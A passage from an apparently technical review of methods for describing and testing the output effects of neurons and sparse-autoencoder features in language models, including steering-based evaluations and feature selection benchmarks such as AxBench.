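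The experiment had no control with random tokens from the whole vocabulary. The "random" tokens in the prompts all came from the lists of the feature under study. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some features would probably have fired whatever the tokens were, and a two-token prompt is an odd input that might activate a feature for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The results show that these 576 features weren't dead, only inactive on the reference data, but not how much the output descriptions helped to find the inputs. Running the same number of prompts with another feature's tokens would test that.

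### Measuring where the unit normally fires

Several methods from 2026 avoid averaging over random text. Liu and colleagues built an agent, DAFI, that clamps a feature in texts that already activate it, by default at the token where it is most active. The agent writes one description of the inputs, one of the outputs and one of the connection between them. For a feature that fires on "cat" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", the connection is that mentions of cats push the model towards affectionate language. The agent then scores all three descriptions and revises those that fail, for up to ten rounds.

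The output score rises when a description covers promoted tokens and falls when it covers suppressed ones. Suppose "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1.5. The description "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", which make up 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. "Words that describe animals" might also cover "fierce", which would lower its score to (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58. A vague description therefore scores lower, and one that confuses promotion with suppression can score below zero.

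On 100 features, DAFI's output descriptions averaged 66.7% on this score and TokenChange's averaged 27.8%. DAFI had an advantage because it revised its descriptions against the same score. It also used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, compared with fewer than 5,000 for TokenChange. Using that many tokens would be hard to justify for every feature in an SAE, but may be worthwhile for the few that matter to a project.

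*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of neurons that play similar roles, and keeps each prompt separate when writing the description. For each prompt, it takes the five most likely next tokens and estimates how much the group contributes to each one's logit, by multiplying each neuron's activation by the slope of the logit. It then rescales these contributions to whole numbers from −10 to 10. If the three changes for "war" in the first table were contributions of this kind, and included the largest in the data, the explainer would see 10 after "trade", 7 after "bidding" and −2 after "garden". It could then write "promotes 'war' after words for commercial rivalry", a description that a list averaged over prompts would not support.

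A second language model then tries to predict the numbers from each description alone, and the method keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the actual numbers. This method has its own limitations, since it misses any token outside the top five and a slope gives little information about the effect of a large clamp.

Arora and colleagues also show that looking only at the token where a neuron fires isn't enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was active on an earlier token more than half the time. Projection misses such contributions. TokenChange includes them because it clamps every position, but it doesn't separate them from the neuron's other effects.

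All these methods describe changes in single tokens. To capture tone or behaviour, one can describe the text that a steered model writes. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's assistant character and other personas, generates 72 texts per feature. It amplifies and suppresses each feature on three sets of prompts and keeps the six resulting groups of texts separate, so the description can include, for example, the separate effects of amplifying and suppressing the feature in role-play. The steering is deliberately strong to make the effects easy to judge, so the descriptions may exaggerate what the feature does at ordinary activations.

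### Asking the model

A more direct approach is to insert a unit's output vector into a model and ask the model what the vector means. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) do this in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, using models that combine an image encoder with a language model. They give the encoder a blank white image, add one SAE feature's vector at every position, and ask the language model what it sees. Since the image is blank, the answer should reflect the feature. Random vectors of the same length gave much worse descriptions, which suggests that the model wasn't just making up plausible descriptions.

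Describing a feature from measured changes in output can correct a bias in descriptions based on activating images. For one feature, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. The first description probably mentioned a bird only because birds often appeared with the branches.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the descriptions by generating images from them and measuring how often such an image activated the feature more than a random photograph did. In Gemma 3, descriptions produced by steering alone scored 0.675, where 0.5 is chance. Descriptions based on the feature's top-activating images scored up to 0.791, and showing the model those images while steering raised the score to 0.838. These tests measure only whether a description identifies what activates the feature, so one that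 correctly described the feature's effect but omitted its trigger would still score badly.

Language models can describe their own units in the same way, but without training, their answers depend heavily on the strength of the injected vector. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, leave the model unchanged and train a small adapter that rescales the vector and adds a fixed vector to it. The fixed vector accounted for about 85% of the best adapter's improvement in validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts the labels of features held out of training. Because the fixed vector is the same for every feature, much of what the adapter learns must be how labels generally sound.

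*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) retrains the model's later layers instead. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also rewards the model for descriptions that another model can use to write activating text.

All three methods start from a vector that the feature writes, but their descriptions are still largely input-based, because the training labels come mostly from activating texts and He and colleagues' reward also depends on activation. Such training favors labeling the "war" feature "business competition". He and colleagues' descriptions did beat Neuronpedia's on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test in all six layers they tried, so the vector may carry some information about effects that the original labels lack. Before being used for steering, though, such a description needs the same check as any other input-based label.

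## Testing whether an output description is true

A description that an explainer model writes from tokens or texts is a hypothesis that needs testing on data the explainer didn't see. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues ran two such tests on GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They only observed when each neuron fired in the first test, then changed activations and looked at the output in the second.

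### Two tests of the GPT-4 explanations

The observational test treats a description as a set of strings and checks whether the neuron fires on every string in the set and on nothing outside it. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 under Bills and colleagues' method. To test whether each neuron fired on strings in the set, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one into a sentence. To test whether it also fired on strings outside the set, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether those passages fitted the description.

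Among the best-scoring 0.6% of descriptions, a neuron fired on average on 64% of the strings that its description covered (precision), and the description covered 50% of the strings on which the neuron fired (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues show how a description can score well and still be half wrong. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score used ten texts, five on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does, so the mistake almost never affects the score.

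The intervention test needs a task whose answer depends on the concept and that the model always gets right. For a neuron described as "years", the prompt could be "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes with "2024". The experimenter runs the model on a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation there, and puts that value into the first run. If the model uses this neuron to represent the year, it should now answer "2001". In symbols, a description passes if

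$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

for every pair of prompts. Here $b$ is the first prompt, $s$ is the second, $z$ is the value of neuron $a$ on $s$, $M$ is the model, and $\tau$ picks out its answer. This is the counterfactual ablation described earlier, with a definite prediction attached.

The team tested descriptions about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover 27% of GPT-4's descriptions. The tasks included converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. Because a single neuron might be too weak to change an answer, they swapped groups of neurons, ranging from 1% of a layer to the whole layer. They selected the groups by GPT-4's score for the concept, at random, or by how closely a neuron's activation followed the relevant words in the test prompts.

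On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons. On number tasks, the chosen neurons did better than random ones but far worse than neurons chosen by activation. So some neurons did affect the answer, but choosing by description missed them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best followed the relevant words, over a thousand in all, accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. The team found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

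This test is demanding because it counts only changed answers. Suppose "2024" leads "2001" by 3 logits, and swapping one neuron narrows the lead to 2.7. The neuron carries some information about the year, but the swap still counts as a failure. GPT-4's descriptions also covered only inputs, so they never predicted a change in the output. A fairer test of an output-based description such as "raises the logits of years" would be to swap in a high activation and measure whether those logits rise.

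### Picking the steered text out of three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test an output description by checking whether it identifies text that the unit has influenced. The model continues three short openings ("I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:") with the unit clamped at each of four values, which gives 12 texts. The process is repeated for two other units chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and all three sets of texts and must choose the set that fits, which it would do a third of the time by guessing. The clamp values match the three units on KL divergence, so the judge can't pick out the right set just because its unit was steered harder.

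Each score below is the percentage of units for which the judge chose correctly. "Activating texts" means the usual input-based description. Ensemble Raw combines all three kinds of evidence before the explainer writes a description, while Ensemble Concat joins the finished descriptions from all three.

| Units | Activating texts | Projection | TokenChange | Ensemble Raw | Ensemble Concat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
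| Gemma-2 2B, residual-stream SAE features | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, feed-forward SAE features | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE features | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward SAE features | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual-stream SAE features | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
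| GPT-2 small, feed-forward SAE features | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 | 37.2 |

The 95% margins are ±2 to 3 points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that output-based descriptions do better than input-based ones on this test across all models. The table supports that for Gemma-2's residual-stream features and for the Llama neurons, and TokenChange also has a clear lead on Gemma-2's feed-forward features. But on Llama's residual-stream features, activating texts beat projection by more than seven points and tied with TokenChange. In GPT-2's residual stream, the three did not really differ. The ensembles had a more consistent advantage, with one or the other scoring highest in five of the seven rows.

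Guessing alone would score 33%, so the percentages overstate how many descriptions fit. If the judge is always right when a description fits and otherwise guesses, a score of 56.5% means that about 35% of the descriptions fit. The top score for Gemma-2, 66.9%, would mean about 50%. Two of the input-based scores, 35.1% and 34.0%, can't be distinguished from guessing.

In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the unit's average activation is higher on the first five.

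| Units | Activating texts | Projection | TokenChange | Ensemble Raw | Ensemble Concat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual-stream SAE features | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B, feed-forward SAE features | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE features | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward SAE features | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 |
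| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| GPT-2 small, residual-stream SAE features | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward SAE features | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 | 24.4 |

Input-based descriptions beat both output-based methods in every row, and Ensemble Raw did best. The neurons' high scores are partly due to the test counting ties as failures. An SAE feature that stays at zero on all ten sentences fails because the two averages are equal. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so even a random description would pass about half the time.

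For the Llama neurons, the team also tried a more elaborate input-based method, which writes several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts activations. This raised the input score from 85.6 to 89.8, but the output score rose only from 36.9 to 39.0, a change within the margin of error. Selecting descriptions that predict activations well therefore did little to improve how well they described the neurons' effects on the output.

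### How many units a comparison needs

The margins in the output table are small because each row averages over many layers. The Gemma-2 rows each contain 2,080 features, but only 40 of them come from any one layer of any one SAE. If the judge is right for 22 of those 40, the score is 55%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{40}} \approx 0.079$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 40% to 70%. A method that scores 45% in one layer and 60% in the next may not have improved. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 380 units. When two methods describe the same units, counting the units on which only one method passes helps, because it removes the variation in how easy the units are.

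Passing the test once is weak evidence that a particular description is right. Suppose half of a batch of descriptions are right, and the judge passes 90% of the right ones and a third of the wrong ones. Of the descriptions that pass once, 73% are right. Of those that pass three times, with new openings and new distractors each time, 95% are right. This assumes that the three results are independent, so repeating the test doesn't help with a description that passes every time for the same bad reason.

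### How a bad description can pass

Two distractors picked at random from an SAE's thousands of features are easy to reject because they usually have nothing to do with the unit under test. A judge given the description "promotes words about war" might only have to reject a set about cooking and a set about software. It would probably choose the same set if the description were "promotes words about violence" or "promotes words about politics". A harder test would use distractors with similar output vectors or similar descriptions, such as a feature for crime and one for business competition. It would also let the judge answer "none of these", which Gur-Arieh and colleagues' prompt does not allow.

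Steered text also tends to repeat the tokens that the explainer saw, and the prompt tells the judge to look for the literal words of the description as well as its themes. One feature in the paper was described as "purchasing activities, including buying, viewing, and downloading products". Steering it at a KL target of 1, higher than the team normally used, produced long runs of "buy" and "purchase". A judge can match that text to the description by spotting keywords, without checking whether the description gets the concept right. For a projection-based description, passing still shows that the tokens read from the weights appear in the output. One could test whether summarizing those tokens in a sentence adds anything by giving the judge the raw token list instead. If the list scores just as well, the test has confirmed only that the tokens appear, not that the summary is accurate.

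In another example, the description, "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", is too narrow. Some of the steered texts mention a contagious disease and an opioid crisis, but others complain about flies in a restaurant and an "invasion of worms in my barn". The feature seems to promote the vocabulary of crisis at any scale, so "global" is wrong, but the judge can still pick this set easily from the keywords. Half of what the judge read came from negative clamps and had no visible connection to the description. Those texts were about films and job prices, among other things.

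The same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the descriptions from tokens and acted as judge. To check the judge, Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked three graduate students to do the three-way task on 100 features. GPT-4o mini was an acceptable substitute for all three under a published test for replacing human annotators with a model. Separately, six students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features directly. They mostly agreed with the automated ranking, but rated the projection descriptions somewhat lower on output than the judge had. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think people miss subtle changes spread over many texts. The judge may also give too much credit for matching words.

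### Measuring how much steering changes the text

A test can also compare text generated while steering a unit with the same model's unsteered text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in its intervention scoring. A description does well if it fits the steered text better than the unsteered text.

The researchers take the prompts for each feature from text that naturally activates it. They collect 40 passages of 64 tokens, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and cut each one off at the first token that activates the feature. They then add a fixed amount to the feature's activation while the model continues the text, choosing the amount to reach a target KL divergence. In a variant, they clamp the feature to zero instead. The explainer gets 10 of the passages and the scoring uses the other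 30, so a description can't score well just by repeating the examples it came from. These prompts test features whose effect depends on context more fairly than the three generic openings do.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that intervention scores in this study correlated negatively with several input-based scores. If so, keeping only the descriptions that predict activations well could leave a set that is worse for steering than the unfiltered one. One plausible reason is that units with very clear triggers often pass information to later layers without recognisably affecting the text, while units close to the output promote clear sets of tokens but have no single clear trigger. However, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, interpret earlier work as showing that the two kinds of score often correlate. The relationship may depend on whether one compares units, layers or methods.

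FADE is a set of four scores for one description. Three of them concern inputs. The fourth, faithfulness, measures how much steering can increase the share of texts that contain the described concept. The model continues random passages of ordinary text while the experimenter multiplies the unit's activation by several factors, including negative ones. For SAE features, which are usually at zero, the factors multiply the highest activation seen in the dataset instead. A second model rates how strongly the concept appears in each continuation. If $\mathbf{R}$ lists the share of texts with the concept at each factor, and $R_0$ is the share with the unit set to zero, then

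$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max\big(\max(\mathbf{R}) - R_0,\; 0\big)}{1 - R_0}$$

For example, if 10% of texts mention war with the unit at zero, and the best factor raises this to 40%, the score is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. A score of 1 means that at some factor every text contains the concept.

Unlike the three-way test, this method measures the size of an effect, so a unit that barely changes the text can't score well just because its distractors were worse. But taking the maximum over factors can raise the score by chance. Suppose a unit has no effect, 10% of texts mention the concept whatever the unit's activation, and there are six factors with 20 texts each. The highest rate among the six factors will be about 19% on average, which gives a score of 0.10. Also scoring each unit with another unit's description would show how large this false effect is.

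The formula also doesn't distinguish promoting a concept from suppressing it. Take a neuron that suppresses years. Multiplying its activation by a negative factor makes the model write more years, so the description "promotes years" can get a high score even though it is backwards. Puri and colleagues include negative factors on purpose, because a neuron may encode a concept with negative activations. Anyone who wants to steer with the description should record which factor gave the maximum.

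The result also depends on which model rates the texts. Puri and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4o on whether a text expresses a concept clearly, partly or not at all. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93.4% of the texts without the concept and 79.3% of those that clearly had it, but on only 44.8% of the partial cases. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of free prose, leaves partial cases out of its version of faithfulness. This makes the ratings more reliable but can inflate the rate. If 4 of 20 texts clearly contain the concept, 10 partly do and 6 don't, leaving out the partial cases raises the rate from 4 out of 20 to 4 out of 10.

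### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

A good score should fall when a description gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks on scoring methods. Both start with a correct description and a list of the inputs it covers. The missing-labels check removes a random half of those inputs from the list, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels check doubles the list by adding random inputs, as if the description were too broad. A scoring method passes if each change lowers the score for more than 90% of units, in real networks and in simulations.

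Only five of the 18 methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap ratio from Network Dissection, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives the results from real networks for six of the 18.

| Scoring method | Units whose score fell, labels removed | Units whose score fell, labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
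| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Overlap ratio | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the label fits measures recall. For the neuron that fires on dogs and cats, "animal" gets a perfect score because every top image shows an animal. Precision has the opposite fault and gives "dog" a perfect score, even though the neuron also fires on cats. The fourth row is close to Bills and colleagues' method, which helps explain why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in descriptions with high scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test resembles the third row, so it probably favours overly narrow descriptions.

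These checks cover only input-based explanations. Checking an output-based explanation requires a list of possible outputs, a measured effect on each, and a decision about which ones the description covers. The list has to include outputs that don't change, because otherwise an overly broad description isn't penalized. Suppose a vocabulary has 100 tokens, and a unit raises the logits of "war", "battle", "army" and "siege" by 2 each and doesn't change the others.

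| Description covers | Share of the total rise covered | Share of covered tokens that rise | Overlap ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only "war" and "battle" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| All four and four unaffected tokens | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Only the last two columns penalise both mistakes. The three-way judge test would probably pass all three descriptions, since each fits the steered text better than two random sets would.

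The same reasoning applies to output scores from 2026. Several teams built their own tests that year, but no shared benchmark for output descriptions seems to have become standard. DAFI's score doesn't penalise a description for covering tokens that the unit leaves unchanged. In the earlier example, "affectionate words" scored 0.83, and a description that covered every word in the language would score (6 − 1.5)/6, or 0.75. ADAG's correlation score covers only the five most likely tokens for each prompt, so if a description wrongly included many unlikely tokens, that wouldn't lower its score.

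*Many Are My Names* relies on consistency instead. Its judge, Qwen-3.7 Max, reads a feature's 72 steered texts together with 36 unsteered ones, names the most coherent change, and marks each text that shows it. The researchers keep a feature only if the effect appears in at least 10 of the 12 texts in two or more of the six steering groups, and then inspect the remaining features by hand. If an effect appeared by chance in half of all texts, a feature would pass this rule about 0.5% of the time, assuming independent texts. A vague effect such as "a confident tone", which might fit 80% of texts whatever the steering, would pass about 94% of the time. The judge should be able to rule out such effects, but only if it checks for them in the unsteered texts. The judge also names the effect after reading the texts, so a stricter test would have a second judge look for the same effect in new texts.

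A good check on any of these tests is to try it first on a unit whose effect is already known. Oikarinen and colleagues did this for input-based scores, using classification neurons, whose correct labels are known, and found that correlation was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones. For output-based tests, an experimenter could build an artificial unit that adds the average of the twelve months' unembedding vectors to the last layer's residual stream. The correct description is "promotes the names of months". The experimenter would then test it against two wrong descriptions, "promotes the names of summer months", which is too narrow, and "promotes words about time", which is too broad. If the correct description doesn't score highest, the test can't show that a description of an unknown unit has the right scope.

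## Choosing units for steering by their effect on the output

A unit chosen for steering by its input-based label detects the desired concept, but amplifying it often fails to make the model produce that concept. A language model has to keep track of the word it has just read as well as predict the next one. A unit that fires on "primary" may only record that the current word is "primary", information that later layers use to predict a word like "school". Amplifying the unit makes the model continue as if it had just read "primary", so it doesn't output the word itself.

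In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compare two SAE features of Gemma-2. Feature 9508 in layer 8 fires on "primary", and projecting its output weights onto the vocabulary also gives variants of "primary". They amplified it while the model continued the words "She saw a". At medium strength the model wrote about a teacher, and at high strength it repeated "school" over and over. Feature 8827 in layer 22 projects to "hair" but doesn't fire on that word. At a suitable strength the model wrote a fluent sentence about the intended concept, describing a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess". When the feature was amplified too much, the model repeated "hair".

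### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues use two scores to tell such features apart. Both start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens with the highest values in the feature's vocabulary projection.

For the input score, they collect 20 to 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and take the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens, the score is the share of them that appear in $\ell$:

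$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T \mid t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add ten times the highest activation of any feature on the prompt to the feature under study. They then find $\ell^*$, the token in $\ell$ that the model now ranks highest. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

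$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

| Feature | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| "primary" (layer 8) | 0.82 | 0.000005 |
| "hair" (layer 22) | 0 | 0.81 |

The rank term hardly affects the output score. A token with a probability of 1% can have at most 99 tokens ahead of it, and Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000, so the term is at least 0.9996. The score is therefore almost equal to the rise in one token's probability on one prompt. It also includes the effect of losing the SAE's reconstruction error in the steered run. A feature that raises "hair" to 80% scores about 0.8, while one that raises 20 hair-related words to 4% each scores only 0.04, even though it has just as much effect on the topic.

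The output score also misses any effect on tokens outside the list. Amplifying the "primary" feature consistently leads to text about teachers and schools, but "school" isn't among the feature's leading projected tokens, and the score is almost zero. Arad and colleagues class the sentence about the teacher as "no steering effect", which is right if the goal is the word "primary" but not if the goal is text about education. The input score has a similar limitation. A feature that fires on "cat" and promotes "cute" and "lovely" would have an input score near zero, although it detects cats well.

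### Scores by depth

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low.

Part of this pattern may come from the projection. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, so an early feature that records the current token will usually project to that token. Liu and colleagues, who built the DAFI agent, also found that projected tokens in shallow layers often resemble the tokens that activate the feature. A near-zero output score in an early layer could mean the feature does little, or that later layers turn its contribution into other tokens.

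Few features score high on both measures, and those that do can be poor choices for steering. Feature 6820 in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B has an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Its top projected token is "contact", but steering with it produces "the lenses of the lenses". "Lenses" is further down the projected list, so promoting it counts toward the output score. Another such feature has "entered" as its top projected token, but steering with it makes the model repeat "into". In both cases the model seems to write what would follow the top token instead of the token itself.

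To check this more widely, Arad and colleagues measured how often the generated tokens occur next to the feature's top token in ordinary text. They occurred together much more often for features with an input score of at least 0.1 than for features with low input scores, whatever the output score. The comparison covers only 100–200 token pairs per model, but it suggests rejecting features with high input scores even when their output scores are good.

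### How much filtering helps

To test whether the output score predicts successful steering, Arad and colleagues had the model continue 50 short openings by up to 20 tokens, at 12 steering strengths. They defined generation success as the average number of times tokens from $\ell$ appear in a continuation. They discarded strengths that gave more than three appearances, which usually meant repetition, and chose the remaining strength that best balanced success and fluency.

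Without filtering, the average was about 0.5–0.6 appearances per text. Removing the roughly 60% of features with output scores below 0.01 raised the average by around 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the average to 1.1–1.4. Using random subsets of the same sizes did not significantly improve it.

Some of this gain comes from choosing later layers. Features from roughly the last 40% of each model averaged about 0.8 without any filter, and filtering by output score raised this to 1.1–1.4 as well. The test is also partly circular, because the output score and generation success are based on the same 20 tokens. It shows that a quick check on one prompt predicts results on 50 others, which is useful, but it doesn't show that a reader would recognise the intended concept in the text.

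The check takes about six seconds per feature on one A40 graphics processor. Scoring all 16,384 features of a typical Gemma-2 SAE would take about 27 hours, so it makes sense to shortlist features by projection first.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and other methods. It uses 500 concepts per layer, taken from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, the steered model answers ten ordinary instructions at each of 14 strengths. A language model gives every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. The benchmark uses half of the instructions to choose the best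 strength and the other half to measure the result.

SAEs steered poorly, averaging 0.165 over four layers of two Gemma-2 models, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Wu and colleagues then tried choosing features by how well their activations separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. This is strong evidence that choosing features that better detect a concept doesn't improve steering.

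The benchmark's concepts come from labels that mostly describe activating texts, so the benchmark tests whether steering with a feature produces the concept the feature detects. A feature that activates on texts about elections and promotes "week" would score close to zero for the concept "elections", even if it steers well towards dates. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the result. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which treats an SAE as a set of probes without known labels, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

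Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE part of the benchmark on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B, with and without their filter. The table combines their results with the published ones.

| Method | Run by | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, no filter | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
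| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction learned from labelled examples) | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | Wu and colleagues | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's headline result is a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing its scores of 0.546 and 0.470 with the published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But Arad and colleagues used a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o mini), different instructions and a different rule for choosing the steering strength. Even without filtering, their runs scored much higher than the published ones, 2.8 times as high at layer 31. The effect of filtering is therefore better measured against their own unfiltered runs, where it improved the score by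 a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

The same problem affects the comparison with other methods. Arad and colleagues report that filtered SAEs beat the other representation-based methods at layer 31 and reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20. At layer 31, filtered SAEs score 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scores 0.401, but ReFT-r1 might also have scored higher under the new judge. The 90.7% figure matches the ratio to LoRA's score (0.546 / 0.602 = 0.907), but LoRA isn't the best method at layer 20. Filtered SAEs reach 86.7% of ReFT-r1's score at that layer, 70% of LoReFT's and 51% of prompting's.

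The filtered averages also cover only the features that pass, while the other methods' averages cover every concept. If a fifth of the layer-20 features passed the threshold of 0.1, the remaining four fifths would average about 0.23, and the filter wouldn't help someone who wanted one of those concepts. Filtering helps users avoid features that won't work, but it doesn't improve any feature. A fair comparison would score prompting and LoRA only on the concepts whose features pass.

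### A failed transfer, and two other filters

Liu and colleagues tested the output-score filter on 500 concepts in layer 20 of the smaller Gemma-2 2B, following AxBench's procedure, and found no improvement. They measured the average steering score at every level of coverage, meaning the share of features kept, which avoids judging a filter only by a small group of kept features. In their own filter, a language model reads DAFI's descriptions and scores and judges whether the feature would suit the concept. This filter's area under the curve of steering score against coverage was 30.5% larger than the output score's and 23.2% larger than with no filter, which puts the output score about 6% below no filter.

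This doesn't refute the result on the 9B model, as Liu and colleagues point out, because the model size, judge, instructions and choice of strength all differed. The strength may matter a lot. Arad and colleagues allowed factors up to 100, while in the 2B model scores fell beyond a factor of 2, and the text was mostly repetition from 3 upwards. A filter that tests features at a factor of 10 may favour ones that work only at strengths too high for the smaller model. DAFI's filter also has the advantage of checking the output description against the wanted concept, which the output score doesn't take into account.

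Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, drop the projected list altogether. They amplify one feature and measure how much the next-token distribution changes, using the average negative log-probability of its $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

Features with the largest change in $C_k$, in either direction, become candidates for steering. A higher $C_k$ usually means higher confidence, although the paper describes the relationship the other way around. For example, if the top two probabilities go from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.05, $C_2$ rises from 1.04 to 1.55. The discrepancy doesn't affect which features are selected, because the selection ignores the sign of the change.

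Wang and colleagues report steering scores that were 52.52% higher on average across three models than when features were chosen by the output score. They tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which may account for some of the gain. Their measure can detect the "school" effect that the output score misses, but it doesn't show what a feature promotes, so a feature chosen this way still needs an output description. An entropy neuron could rank near the top because it changes the model's confidence, even though it doesn't push the text towards any concept.

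They also compared 90 SAEs on how well language models could describe what activates their features and on how well those features steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among features with large changes in $C_k$, the correlation disappeared.

### Ranking features by their activations

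Many steering methods use a set of features instead of one. They compare activations on examples with and without the wanted behaviour, rank the features by the difference, and amplify or suppress the top $k$. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested four such rankings on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-2 7B, with tasks such as making text more positive or less toxic. As $k$ grew from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose and then levelled off or fell.

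In another test they kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with features picked at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets did better than the original top 100. This shows that better sets exist, but not that the rankings are useless, because the best of 32 draws can easily beat a single set by luck.

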